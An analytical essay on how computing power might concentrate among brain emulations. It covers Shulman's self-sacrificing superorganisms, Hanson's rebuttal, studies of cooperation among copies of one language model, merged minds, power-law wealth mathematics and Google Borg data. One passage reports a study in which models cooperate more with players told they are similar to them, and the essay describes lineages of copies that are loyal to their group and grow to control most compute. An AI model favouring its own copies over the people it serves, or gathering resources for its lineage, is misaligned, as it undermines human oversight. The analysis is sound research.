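Computing power can become concentrated even if every mind stays the size of a human brain. A million emulations that pool their earnings and follow one plan control computing power as a single owner would. Emulations of the same person seem most likely to do this, because they start with the same memories and attachments. All the copies descended from one scanned person form a clan, but its members may quarrel and compete for the same jobs. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a more unified group, the superorganism, whose members are related copies that accept their own deletion when it serves the group's aims. He argues that superorganisms would probably take over an unregulated market in emulated labour.

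### What a group gains when its members accept deletion

Human productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and nobody works while asleep. An employer could save an emulation's state at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. The hardware would then run another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the employer would let one copy learn the material and then duplicate that copy, as employers do in Hanson's scenario.

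Suppose an emulation with a human daily routine works eight hours at 60% of its peak rate and sleeps or relaxes for the other sixteen. It does the equivalent of 4.8 hours of peak work a day. If the same machine instead ran one-hour copies one after another, each spending 15 minutes reading its instructions and the rest working at peak rate, they would do 18 hours of peak work a day. That is nearly four times as much, but 24 copies would be deleted each day.

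That gain comes only once, but training experiments could produce gains repeatedly. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. If each round of experiments added 2%, 35 rounds would double productivity.

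Similar methods could produce trustworthy workers. All copies begin from one saved state, which an owner can examine exhaustively through psychological tests, staged temptations and direct inspection of the software. The owner then knows the loyalties of every copy at the moment it starts. Later experience might change those loyalties, but members of a superorganism would agree to end their own existence before that happened.

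Shulman's last advantage concerns trade secrets. Somebody who pays for years of experiments to improve an emulation has to earn the money back. A stolen emulation is a complete worker, so pirates would have far more to gain than they do from software today, and patents and copyright would be hard to enforce. The improved copies could also ruin the investment by multiplying until their wages fell to subsistence. Copies with the same stable aims could limit their numbers without a court to enforce the limit.

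### How a small edge becomes a large share

A small advantage matters so much here because emulations whose wages only cover their hardware have no money to spare. A competitor who can pay slightly more for hardware, or work for slightly less, drives them out.

In the earlier invented example, 36 million emulations each earned $10,000 a year and spent all of it on hardware. Suppose a new lineage does 10% more work on the same machine. If its copies multiply freely, the price of an ordinary worker's yearly output falls to $9,091. An improved copy still earns $10,000 at that price, but an ordinary emulation loses $909 a year and cannot continue. If the lineage instead limits its numbers to hold the price just under $10,000, ordinary emulations still fail to cover their costs, and the lineage makes a profit of about $1,000 a year per copy.

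| Case | Price of an ordinary worker's yearly output | Emulations running | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lineage has an edge | $10,000 | 36 million ordinary | none |
| 10% edge, free copying | $9,091 | 39.6 million improved | none |
| 10% edge, limited copying | just under $10,000 | 32.7 million improved | about $33 billion |

If factories can't supply more hardware, the lineage wins by outbidding others for what exists, since its copies can afford 10% more rent than anybody else. Either way, one lineage ends up running on all the hardware in that occupation. Its members must show restraint for it to make a profit, which it can spend on more experiments.

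The argument depends on three assumptions: enough capable people would accept deletion once copied, competition is close to perfect, and rivals can't quickly obtain the same improvements.

### Who would accept deletion

Shulman cites the philosophy of personal identity as evidence that such people exist. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, such as overlapping chains of memory and intention, rather than being the same person. Someone who agrees might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than waking with no memory of a party. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer toward the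 view that the traveller dies.

The 2020 round of the survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to this report's subject. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 27% of respondents thought the person would survive this and 54% thought the person would die, compared with 35% and 40% for the teletransporter. The 2009 and 2020 rounds polled different populations, so the figures don't show a change of opinion.

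Both questions are about a person who continues in one successor. A copy deleted after an hour's work has no successor that remembers the hour. Its earlier saved state survives, as do other copies made from that state, which Shulman calls "copy-siblings". He acknowledges that the survey didn't ask about them. Someone could therefore accept the teletransporter without accepting the life he describes.

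He has two replies that don't depend on the survey. People already die for causes, and a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Training could also lead a person to care about other copies. Suppose an emulation cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into two. It cares equally about both, so it has reason to make each care about the other.

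The market also needs only a few willing people. If 27% of the workers in an occupation were willing, and willingness were unrelated to skill, the best willing worker would on average rank about fourth overall. Even if only one in a thousand were willing, a large occupation would include some very good candidates. This assumption is the easiest to defend, but somebody who agrees in advance may no longer agree when the hour is up.

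### Rivals who hold out or catch up

Sotala and Valpola (2012) suggest in *Coalescing Minds* that a tiny edge might be enough. If the best worker in a field is 0.1% more effective than the second best and will accept any number of copies, every employer might choose the best one, who would then have millions of times as many copies as the second best. But with the figures above, a 0.1% disadvantage costs an ordinary emulation only about $10 a year, which a regular customer, a good location or small savings would outweigh. An edge of 10% could overcome many such obstacles, so the size of the gains from deletion matters more than the logic of the bidding.

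Outbidding also works only against emulations that rent their hardware. An emulation that owns its machine can keep running on it, though it forgoes the rent it could have charged. Laws could protect renters too, by limiting copies or banning deletion. Shulman replies that a country with such laws might fall behind one without them, because an emulation economy could double every few weeks, and a lasting difference in growth would soon become a difference in power. His argument holds only if countries can't agree on common rules first.

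The assumption about improvements is probably the weakest. A teaching method that works on anybody will spread once a rival hears of it, so a lasting lead has to come from methods that suit only one clan, or from keeping the improved emulation secret. Secrecy gets harder as the lineage grows. If thieves copied the file from one machine in ten million each year, a lineage on 32.7 million machines would have about three thefts a year, and its secret would last less than four months on average.

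Loyalty offers some protection, since a stolen copy of a devoted member might refuse to work for the thief, though the thief could run experiments on it too. Four months might also be long enough, because in an economy that doubles every month, a lineage could grow sixteenfold in that time without taking anything from its rivals.

### Hanson's reply

In October 2011, Hanson answered Shulman in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He disputes the general claim that evolution leads to superorganisms because shared values are easy to achieve and coordination is valuable. He also disputes the narrower claim that these reasons are especially strong for emulations.

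On the general claim, Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, which would be no harder to install everywhere than to vary from place to place. Hanson doubts that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift apart too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. He also observes that in both nature and human organisations, winning systems often enforce shared values on a small scale but achieve much less on a large one. A brain is more unified than a species, for example, and a firm is more unified than a nation. Perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination and aren't always needed for it. He concludes that if sharing values became more worthwhile, groups would be somewhat larger than now, but still far smaller than a whole civilisation.

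A reader of the post added that copies with identical values don't always cooperate. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, each will put itself first, and they will compete. The members of a superorganism need to share a devotion to the group or its chain of command, but they could differ in everything else.

In his objections to the emulation claim, Hanson argues that a central emulation loses innovation if it allows only short-lived copies of itself. Copies that stay in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped humans for loyal teamwork, so selecting harder for loyalty would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

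He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains Shulman lists while using few resources. Farmers long lived with the risk of starving if their land produced too little, and they didn't need to love their competitors for farming to become more efficient. Emulations have an extra advantage, because a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists, including what it starts with and that it will end when it can no longer pay. This would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less strongly than a superorganism selects for devotion. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other clans. Extending these rights to dealings within a clan would take few additional resources.

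Hanson is persuasive about scale. Shulman shows why copies might sacrifice themselves for a group, but not why the group would keep growing after its branches had specialised. Contracts are a less complete answer to the problem of deletion, since a copy that changes its mind in its last hour has little to lose by breaking one. They are also little use against pirates, who are not party to them. Hanson's own economy, in which short-lived copies do most of the work, needs either copies that reliably accept deletion or owners who can switch them off. If owners can switch off unwilling copies, they capture part of the productivity gain without any shared values, and superorganisms lose some of their advantage.

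In a note added to the post, Hanson concedes part of the case. He says that training emulations will have some natural efficient scale, and that all the workers in a range of tasks will be copies of one intensely trained original and will find it a bit easier to coordinate. The two authors therefore agree that a single lineage might fill a whole occupation, but they disagree about whether the 32.7 million copies in the example above would be one holder of compute or millions of separate holders that happen to think alike.

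### A few hundred clans

Hanson's own forecast lies between those two. He expects trillions of emulations or more, most of them copied from a few hundred well-known people. A few clans would dominate each occupation, much as a few brands dominate most categories of goods. Emulations might prefer to deal with types of person they had come to know over a lifetime, which would help the leading clans.

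He also expects each clan to share a reputation and govern its members. People who share a surname today mostly succeed or fail separately, but clan members resemble one another far more, so a customer cheated by one has good reason to distrust the rest. That gives the clan a motive to police its members and promote a common style, and the members would then tend to succeed or fail together.

Hanson thinks that the largest clan would probably hold no more than a third of the total, and that even great concentration is consistent with strong competition. If one of 300 clans had a third of all compute and the others split the rest equally, the Herfindahl index would be 0.11, the same as for nine equal holders. If every emulation counted as a separate holder, the index would be close to zero.

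Hanson's clans don't grow further because success in one occupation doesn't carry over fully to the next. Firms have the same difficulty managing too many kinds of product. A clan whose lawyers and engineers trusted each other completely, despite years in different jobs, could pool their earnings and expand across occupations. So the difference between Hanson's few hundred competitors and Shulman's superorganisms depends largely on whether copies can specialise and still stay loyal to one another.

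### How well copies of one AI model work together

No emulations exist to test this on, but operators can already run many instances of one language model. These resemble Shulman's peak-state copies in that each starts a task from the same stored parameters and normally ends without objecting. Recent experiments show that starting from the same parameters does not make the instances work well together.

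In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents built on the same model one new feature each to add to the same software. The agents could message each other, but each could see only its own assignment. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

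Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, found a similar drop with mazes. They tested 32 models, giving each of two identical copies a map with about half the squares hidden. Almost all the models did worse in pairs than a single copy did when given both maps. In one failed attempt, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions by row and column, and the other copy read them as column and row.

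Better organisation can remove much of this loss. *Relic* (2026) compares three setups on 47 of the CooperBench tasks, all using Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26 tasks, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair organised by the Relic system completed 28. The organised pair did at least as well as the single agent, though its two-task lead is too small to mean much.

Whether a team outperforms a single agent also depends on the type of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations with equal compute. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis that divides into parts, but up to 70% worse on planning in which each step depends on the last. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a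 central coordinator. These results support the earlier argument that one mind does better at serial work, and they suggest that a large group of copies would need managers even if none of the copies were selfish.

Similarity helps copies make the same choice but gets in the way when they need to make different ones. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked human volunteers and 16 models to name things such as a letter or a city. When the rules rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two humans 31%. When the rules rewarded different answers, the copies agreed 27% of the time and the humans 3.5%. A manager can avoid this problem by numbering the copies and assigning each a different job. Shared errors are harder to fix, because a thousand copies that make the same mistake provide no more evidence than one.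 *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many members of a team contribute independent evidence.

These experiments measure skill at working together rather than willingness to make sacrifices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) comes closer to measuring willingness. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Modern models betrayed almost every time in the standard game. But when the experimenters told them how similar the other player was, six of the nine models switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. The experimenters collected only ten answers per decision, and the models had nothing real to lose.

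Far larger groups already exist. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), around ten thousand OpenAI agents running at once produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Human researchers chose the problems and moved agents between them, so the case doesn't show whether the agents could have organised themselves. It also doesn't show how much the group's size helped, because nobody tried a single agent for comparison.

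The results support Hanson's point that identical minds can coordinate badly, but they are weak evidence about how badly emulations would do. A copied person would have a lifetime of practice at working with others and could remember a misunderstanding and avoid it next time, while most of these agents had no shared history. On the other hand, a copied person might care about staying alive, and none of these experiments put the agents' survival at stake.

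### Minds that merge

Copies often fail because one doesn't know what the other has seen. Sotala and Valpola consider minds that wouldn't need to send messages because their brains are directly connected. They call the result a coalescence. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them, creating a split brain, each half has its own knowledge, preferences and attention. They reason that connecting two brains with a similar number of links should produce one mind with access to what both knew.

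Joining the brains of living people is far off. It would take at least millions of connections, and the implants that Sotala and Valpola describe had around a hundred. For two emulations on the same computer, linking a neuron in one brain to a neuron in the other might be no different from adding a link within one brain. The two would still have to learn what each other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect a living brain to need months or years to grow together with an artificial extension. If emulations needed a year, a pair running at 1,000 times human speed would finish in about nine hours.

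Simply merging copies of a brain would probably leave them with only one focus of attention, so even a thousand copies could think about only one thing at a time. This is because rival interpretations compete in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and regions reinforce one another until most of them represent the same thing. Sotala and Valpola propose an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that would keep several trains of thought from interfering with one another while all of them update the same memories.

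A merged mind would differ from a well-coordinated team in how it combines knowledge. In a team, an economist can use a fact from physics only if she suspects it exists and asks, or if a physicist guesses that it is relevant and tells her. A merged mind could notice the connection itself, because the same train of thought can reach both bodies of knowledge. A full merger also leaves nobody with separate goals, whereas a team member with private goals can leave the hard work to others. Shulman's superorganism is still a team by these standards, because its members share aims but learn what the others know only by being told. There are many degrees between a team and a full merger, such as an occasional exchange of memories. The limits on size and speed described earlier also apply to a merged mind, whereas a clan can spread across the world and wait for its messages.

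Sotala and Valpola list several reasons why minds might refuse to merge. They may want to keep secrets or their separate identities. An enemy might send in a deliberately flawed mind. Their goals may also differ more than they seemed to. Two minds that merge to promote communism might discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and want to split again. Nobody knows whether contracts they signed while merged would bind both after the split.

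If merging made minds more productive, the market would favour minds willing to lose their identity, as it favours those that accept deletion in Shulman's account. At the extreme, Sotala and Valpola imagine merged minds that have traded or stolen so many memories that they differ only in their basic goals. A measure of concentration would then have to count the goals that compute serves rather than the minds that hold it.

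## How chance and reinvestment make a few shares outgrow the rest

Fast minds, loyal copies and merged minds would all gain computing power by outperforming their rivals, but a few minds could also end up with most of it even if none were better than the others. Suppose two emulations own equal amounts of hardware, invest equally well and reinvest everything they earn, and that luck moves each one's wealth up or down by about 20% a year, independently of the other. The luckier one would typically own about seven times as much as the other after a century and about 400 times as much after a thousand years, because each year's percentage gain or loss applies to everything accumulated so far.

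Human fortunes rarely last that long, because their owners die, heirs divide them and governments tax them. Emulations wouldn't have to die, so their fortunes might last much longer. Economists have a fairly simple theory of how inequality depends on how long fortunes last.

### The tail exponent

Among cities, firms and personal fortunes, the share larger than *x* falls roughly as 1/*x*^α once *x* is large, where α (alpha) is called the tail exponent. If α is 2, a quarter as many people have over $20 million as have over $10 million. If α is 1, half as many do, so a lower exponent means more very large fortunes. Economists also call α the Pareto exponent, after Vilfredo Pareto, who found the pattern in incomes, and the case where α is 1 is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf (Gabaix 2016).

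Under Zipf's law, every size range whose upper limit is twice its lower limit holds the same total. Hanson's blog post *Inequality Math* gives the example that as many people live in cities of 100,000 to 200,000 as in cities of one to two million. Firms also follow the law closely. Gabaix's encyclopedia article *power laws* reproduces an estimated exponent of 1.059 for US firms by number of employees in 1997, compared with exactly 1 under Zipf's law.

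If all holdings follow a power law with α above 1, the largest 1% of holders own 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total. This formula assumes an unlimited number of holders. The table compares its results with those for a million holders, where the *n*th largest holding is proportional to 1/*n*^(1/α).

| α | Share of top 1%, unlimited holders | Share of top 1%, a million holders | Share of largest, a million holders |
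|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1.4 | 27% | 26% | 0.6% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% | 3.5% |
| 1 | approaches 100% | 68% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | over 99.9% | 61% |

Zipf's law is the borderline case. With a million holders, the holdings are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to a millionth. These fractions add up to about 14.4, so the largest holder has about 7% of the total. The sum grows very slowly as more holders join. With a trillion holders it is 28.2, so the largest has 3.5%, while the top 1% have 84%. The number of top holders who together own half the total is about three-quarters of the square root of the population, or 750 out of a million and 750,000 out of a trillion. A growing population therefore makes compute more concentrated overall but reduces the largest holder's share, as Hanson points out in another post, *Future Wealth Inequity*.

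When α is below 1, the largest holder's share doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of holders grows. If α is 0.5, for example, the holdings are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These numbers add up to less than 1.65 however many holders there are, so the largest holder always has at least about 61% of the total.

Real shares would vary by chance around these figures. *The Two-Parameter Poisson–Dirichlet Distribution Derived from a Stable Subordinator* (Pitman and Yor, 1997) studies a family of probability distributions that describes such shares when the number of holders is unlimited. One way to generate them, from a theorem restated in *Limit Theorems Associated With The Pitman-Yor Process* (2016), is to replace the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on with the times of random events that happen once per second on average, raise each time to the power −1/α, and divide each result by their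 sum.

The expected Herfindahl index of these shares is 1 − α. It is 0.1 when α is 0.9, the same as for ten equal holders, and 0.5 when α is 0.5, the same as for two. These values don't change even if the population grows from a million to a trillion.

### How random growth produces the exponent

The standard explanation for such distributions is proportional random growth, in which luck changes each holding by a percentage that doesn't depend on its size. Gabaix's longer survey, *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, sets out the mathematics. A simplified version takes only a few steps.

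Measure each fortune as a multiple of the average, so that growth of the whole economy drops out. Each year, a fraction *d* of fortunes break up, and new ones of ordinary size take their place. A fortune that is about to grow by a factor γ will end the year above some high threshold *x* if it starts the year above *x*/γ. Under a power law, γ^α times as many fortunes are above *x*/γ as are above *x*. Next year's number above *x* is therefore this year's number, multiplied by the average of γ^α and by the fraction that survive. The distribution is stable if these two factors cancel out:

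(1 − *d*) × average of γ^α = 1.

If relative growth is zero on average and its standard deviation (the volatility) is *s*, the average of γ^α is approximately 1 + α(α − 1)*s*²/2. When *d* is small, this leaves

α(α − 1) = 2*d*/*s*².

Suppose that each year a fortune is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, and 1% of fortunes break up. The right-hand side is then 0.5, which makes α about 1.37. As a check, 1.2 to the power 1.37 is 1.28, and 0.8 to the power 1.37 is 0.74. Their average is 1.01, and multiplying it by the 99% of fortunes that survive gives about 1.

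If only 0.1% of fortunes break up each year, α falls to about 1.05. Higher volatility also lowers α, which is 1.11 at 40% volatility and a break-up rate of 1%. α depends only on the ratio of *d* to *s*², so an economy in which everything happened a thousand times faster would reach the same exponent a thousand times sooner. This speed-up could be important for emulations, because the process is otherwise slow. At a break-up rate of 0.1% a year, an average fortune lasts a thousand years, and the distribution needs at least about that long to settle.

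Gabaix stresses that a stable distribution requires some friction, such as break-ups or a minimum size. Without it, the largest fortunes keep pulling away from the rest, as in the example of the two emulations. But what happens to small fortunes usually doesn't affect the tail exponent, which is close to 1 when the friction is very weak. Zipf's law, the case where the exponent is about 1, is therefore not evidence that the largest holders are better than the others. Hanson finds power-law tails even in the sizes of wind-blown sand grains, and he attributes them to random collisions that chip off pieces.

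### When surviving fortunes outgrow the economy

So far, a surviving fortune has grown no faster on average than the economy. If surviving fortunes grow faster than the total by *g* a year, the equation becomes

α*g* + α(α − 1)*s*²/2 = *d*.

The table gives the exponent for a volatility of 20%. A negative *g* means that owners of large fortunes spend or lose enough each year to fall behind.

| *g* per year | α if 1% of fortunes break up each year | α if 0.1% break up each year |
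|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1.78 | 1.53 |
| −0.5% | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.05 |
| 0.05% | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| 0.5% | 1.18 | no stable distribution |
| 1% | no stable distribution | no stable distribution |

No stable distribution exists once *g* reaches *d*, because nothing is left for new fortunes. Today's fortunes start the year with 100% of the total. Over the year, the survivors grow faster than the economy by *g* while break-ups remove *d*, so today's fortunes end up with about 100% + *g* − *d*, and new fortunes get the remaining *d* − *g*. If *g* is 0.5% and *d* is 1%, new fortunes get 0.5% of the total each year. If both are 1%, they get nothing. If *g* were higher than *d*, the old fortunes' share would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible.

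In practice, *g* would have to fall before that happened, since fortunes can't outgrow the total once they make up nearly all of it. Inequality would still persist, because with no room for newcomers, each break-up would leave fewer significant fortunes, and luck would keep widening the gaps between the survivors. Hanson illustrates the boundary in *Inequality Math* with a thousand-person firm that each year typically grows by 1% but has a 1% chance of failing. Its expected number of employees stays the same, and firms like it follow Zipf's law.

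Long-lived fortunes need only a tiny advantage to cross this boundary. At a break-up rate of 0.1%, an extra return of 0.1 percentage points is enough. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports an argument that larger funds earn more because they can hire better money managers and choose from a wider range of investments. He adds that capital becomes ever more concentrated while this lasts. A large holder of compute might have similar advantages, such as bulk discounts on chips.

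An older model that Gabaix attributes to Steindl (1965) produces exponents below 1 without any role for chance. Every fortune starts at the same size and grows at the same rate, while new fortunes keep appearing. The exponent is the growth rate in the number of fortunes divided by the growth rate of each fortune. If the number grows by 1% a year and each fortune by 2%, α is 0.5, and the first holder keeps about half of everything indefinitely because it started first. Gabaix considers the model a poor explanation of city sizes, because it gives Zipf's law only if the two rates are equal. With digital minds, existing holders might expand much faster than new independent holders appear, even if the number of minds was growing rapidly, because most of the new minds could be copies that existing holders owned.

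### Hanson's forecast

In *Future Wealth Inequity*, Hanson predicts that the tail exponent of wealth will fall from about 1.4 among humans to about 1 among emulations. He begins by observing that firms and cities are more unequal than personal fortunes. Firms and cities have long and very unequal lifetimes, can work tolerably well at many sizes, and have little net growth. People, by contrast, live about equally long, tend to spend more as they get richer, and pass on their spending habits only weakly to their heirs.

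An emulation would be more like a firm or city in these respects. Its lifetime would depend mainly on its wealth, so some emulations would last far longer than others. Its spending habits could also stay the same for much longer than a human's. Hanson expects some emulations to spend their wealth on more copies and others to hoard it. A few might consistently reinvest most of their wealth, using something like the Kelly criterion.

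The Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs engineer John Kelly published in 1956, gives the fraction of a fortune to stake on a favourable gamble for the highest long-run growth rate. This is the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. Staking everything has the highest expected gain, 20% per bet, but the first loss wipes out the fortune. Staking half is also too much, since a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $75, and the fortune typically shrinks by about 3% per bet. The Kelly stake is 20%, at which the fortune typically grows by 2% per bet. Over enough bets, a gambler who follows the rule will almost certainly overtake one who always stakes a different fraction. Humans usually retire, spend the money or die before that happens, but an emulation could keep betting for centuries.

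Hanson illustrates the difference with the richest person in the world, who at the time had about $75 billion, or 0.04% of the world's $200 trillion in wealth. With an exponent of 1, that person would have about $7.5 trillion, or 4%. For a population of seven billion, the ranking rule in the first table gives nearly the same shares, 0.04% and 4.3%.

The random-growth formula also supports Hanson's forecast. If 3% of human fortunes break up each year and their volatility is 33%, the exponent is 1.4. These inputs are only illustrative, but a 3% rate means that fortunes last 33 years on average, about a generation. If the break-up rate falls to 0.1% and nothing else changes, the exponent falls to 1.02. Longer-lived fortunes alone could produce the change Hanson expects, even if emulations invested no better than people do. His forecast is about wealth rather than compute, but the two would probably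 go together in an emulation economy.

### Brands and the one-third limit

Hanson thinks groups of emulations, such as clans, could be more unequal than Zipf's law implies, because competing brands already seem to be. *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares* (Kohli and Sah, 2006) analysed 1,171 brands in 91 categories of food and sporting goods sold in the United States. Hanson found in these data that the exponent was below the Zipf value of 1 in 83% of the 48 categories with statistically significant estimates. In most categories, a few large brands had most of the sales, though no brand had more than 75%.

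The exponents alone can overstate how far the leading brands are ahead. Kohli and Sah fit the market share of the brand ranked *r* with the formula *A*(*a* + *r*)^(−*b*), where 1/*b* corresponds to the tail exponent and the constant *a* can flatten the differences between the leading brands. In one food category with 21 brands, *b* is 3.35, which implies an exponent of 0.3. If *a* were zero, the leading brand would have about 87% of the listed brands' sales. But *a* is 16.92, so the formula gives the leader only about 15%, or 1.2 times the runner-up's share.

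Kohli and Sah fit three constants to each category, though some categories have as few as four brands. They leave out brands with less than 1% of the market. In 17 of the 48 food categories, *b* reaches 10, the maximum value they report, typically because a simple exponential curve fits about as well as a power law. *Category–level drivers of the market share–rank power law relationship* covers 790 categories of packaged goods and finds that brands' shares are more equal in categories with many promotions and less equal in those with high prices. The brand data show that a few brands often lead a market, but they are weak evidence for any particular exponent among clans.

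Hanson thinks the largest clan will probably hold no more than a third of the total, and he applies the same limit to individuals, firms, cities and nations. For individuals, this follows easily from his forecast, since under Zipf's law the largest of a trillion holders has only 3.5%. The claim is stronger for clans and other groups, because the ranking rule gives the largest of an unlimited number of holders about a third when α is 0.7, and its share would exceed a third if α were much lower.

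Hanson argues that this need not happen, because one product category differs from the whole economy. Even if exponents are near one half within categories, he reasons, firms overall can still have an exponent near 1 as long as category sizes do and firms struggle to handle many categories at once. This fits the mathematics, since multiplying two power-law quantities gives a product with the lower of the two exponents, as Gabaix explains. A market share can't exceed 100%, so it has no long tail of its own, and category sizes determine the tail for firms. The limit on concentration therefore depends on clans staying specialised, and Hanson says that a new management trick might lead firms worldwide to merge into a few giants.

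### What could keep shares more equal

The forecast's most important assumption is that there are no taxes. Hanson's post *Old Money Goes Broke* describes a model in which each fortune fluctuates at random while redistribution pulls it towards the average. If every holder pays a fraction *c* of its fortune each year and everyone shares the proceeds equally, the wealth exponent is 1 + 2*c*/*s*², where *s* is the volatility. With 20% volatility, a tax of 0.8% a year gives an exponent of 1.4, which is within the post's estimates of 1.3 to 1.5 for the rich. A tax of 2% gives an exponent of 2, at which the top 1% own only 10% of the wealth.

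This works even if no fortune ever breaks up. A modest tax could therefore cancel the effect of immortality, if owners couldn't move their wealth out of its reach. The rich in such a model grow poorer on average, and their numbers hold steady only because poorer people keep becoming rich.

The forecast also depends on luck affecting each fortune separately. A general fall in hardware prices affects all hardware owners equally, so it doesn't change anyone's share. If emulations spread their investments enough that their fortunes varied by only 5% a year relative to the average, the exponent at a break-up rate of 0.1% would be 1.52 rather than 1.05.

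The Kelly criterion complicates Hanson's argument. Investors who follow it avoid risks that bring no extra return, and if they can all buy the same assets, they should all buy much the same mixture. Their fortunes would then rise and fall together. The blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a similar argument about humans after AI has taken over all work. Everybody would have about equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so existing inequality would persist. In that case, luck would neither concentrate compute further nor disperse it.

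Chance would still affect owners differently wherever they couldn't diversify. A clan whose wealth depended on demand for one skill, or on a secret improvement to its own minds, could gain or lose a great deal while other clans were unaffected. Inequality among emulations would therefore depend partly on whether they could sell each other shares in their clans.

Spending on copies can concentrate wealth. An emulation that gives half of its hardware to a copy has only half left, but the two still count as one holder if they pool their decisions. And if wages only cover upkeep, as they do when anybody can copy freely, a copy adds nothing to its maker's wealth. Emulations that like making copies would become numerous and poor, while a few hoarders became rich. Suppose hoarders start with 1% of all wealth and the others spend an extra 2% of their fortunes each year on copies. The hoarders would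 own half of everything after about 230 years and 80% after 300, without any luck or higher returns.

Dividing fortunes among heirs or independent copies also evens out shares less than the break-ups in the formula do, since those return a whole fortune to ordinary size. A fortune 1,000 times the average that splits in two becomes two fortunes 500 times that average. If small fortunes split just as often, all holdings shrink together and the relative differences remain. Division makes shares more equal only if large fortunes split more often than small ones, or into more pieces.

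## How unequally programs share computers today

Nobody can measure how digital minds would divide up computing power, but large companies record in detail how ordinary programs do. The closest case is Google, where a system called Borg decides which programs run on which machines. In *Borg*, Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) analysed the system's records for May 2019, which cover a total of 96,400 machines in eight clusters.

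Tirmazi and colleagues count jobs. A job is whatever an engineer or team submits to Borg as one piece of work, from a script that runs for a moment to a service with thousands of replicas, so it resembles a process in the sense used here. They added up the processor time each job used during the month, measured in hours on a machine of the largest type. A job that used 20 machine-hours might have run on 20 machines for an hour or on one machine for 20 hours.

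The largest 1% of jobs used 99.2% of the processor time, and the largest 0.1% used 93.1%. The figures for memory were almost the same. Half of all jobs used less than a fifth of a second, the average job used 1.19 hours, and the largest used 370,000 hours, as much as 500 machines running all month. Earlier studies of other systems had found that the largest 1% used about half. Use of Google's machines already looked extremely unequal in 2011, when the company released a similar record of one cluster.

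| Processor time | 2011, one cluster | 2019, eight clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of largest 1% of jobs | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| Share of largest 0.1% | 83.0% | 93.1% |
| Tail exponent | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Squared coefficient of variation | 8,375 | 23,312 |

The last row gives the variance of job sizes divided by the square of their average, which is zero when all jobs are the same size. Adding 1 to this number and dividing by the number of jobs gives the Herfindahl index. The 2019 record contains about 24 million jobs, so the index is about 0.001, the same as for a thousand equal jobs. The largest 1% consists of about 240,000 jobs, and the biggest single job used about 1.3% of the total.

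The index also casts doubt on the apparent rise in inequality since 2011. For a single cluster, it was roughly 0.01 in both 2011 and 2019. By 2019, engineers were submitting more than three times as many jobs per hour to each cluster, and the typical job was smaller. Adding many tiny jobs raises the share of the top 1% even if the large jobs divide the machines exactly as before.

### Where the power law stops

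With a tail exponent below 1, the largest job should have a substantial share of the total. By the ranking rule in the previous section, an exponent of 0.69 gives it about a third, and the expected Herfindahl index is 0.31. The actual figures are far lower because the power law doesn't describe the very largest jobs.

Tirmazi and colleagues fitted the power law only to jobs that used more than one machine-hour, and they left out the largest 0.01% as outliers. Within that range it fits very well. But the roughly 2,400 omitted outliers probably used well over half of all the processor time, judging by the fitted curve and the share of the top 0.1%. If the power law had continued to the top, the largest job would have used more than 100 million machine-hours, but all the machines together could supply at most 72 million that month.

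Some limit therefore bends the curve, such as the size of a cluster, the length of the record or the amount of work any one team needs done. Digital minds would also face limits, though not necessarily the same ones. A tail exponent measured among mid-sized holders poorly predicts how much the largest would have.

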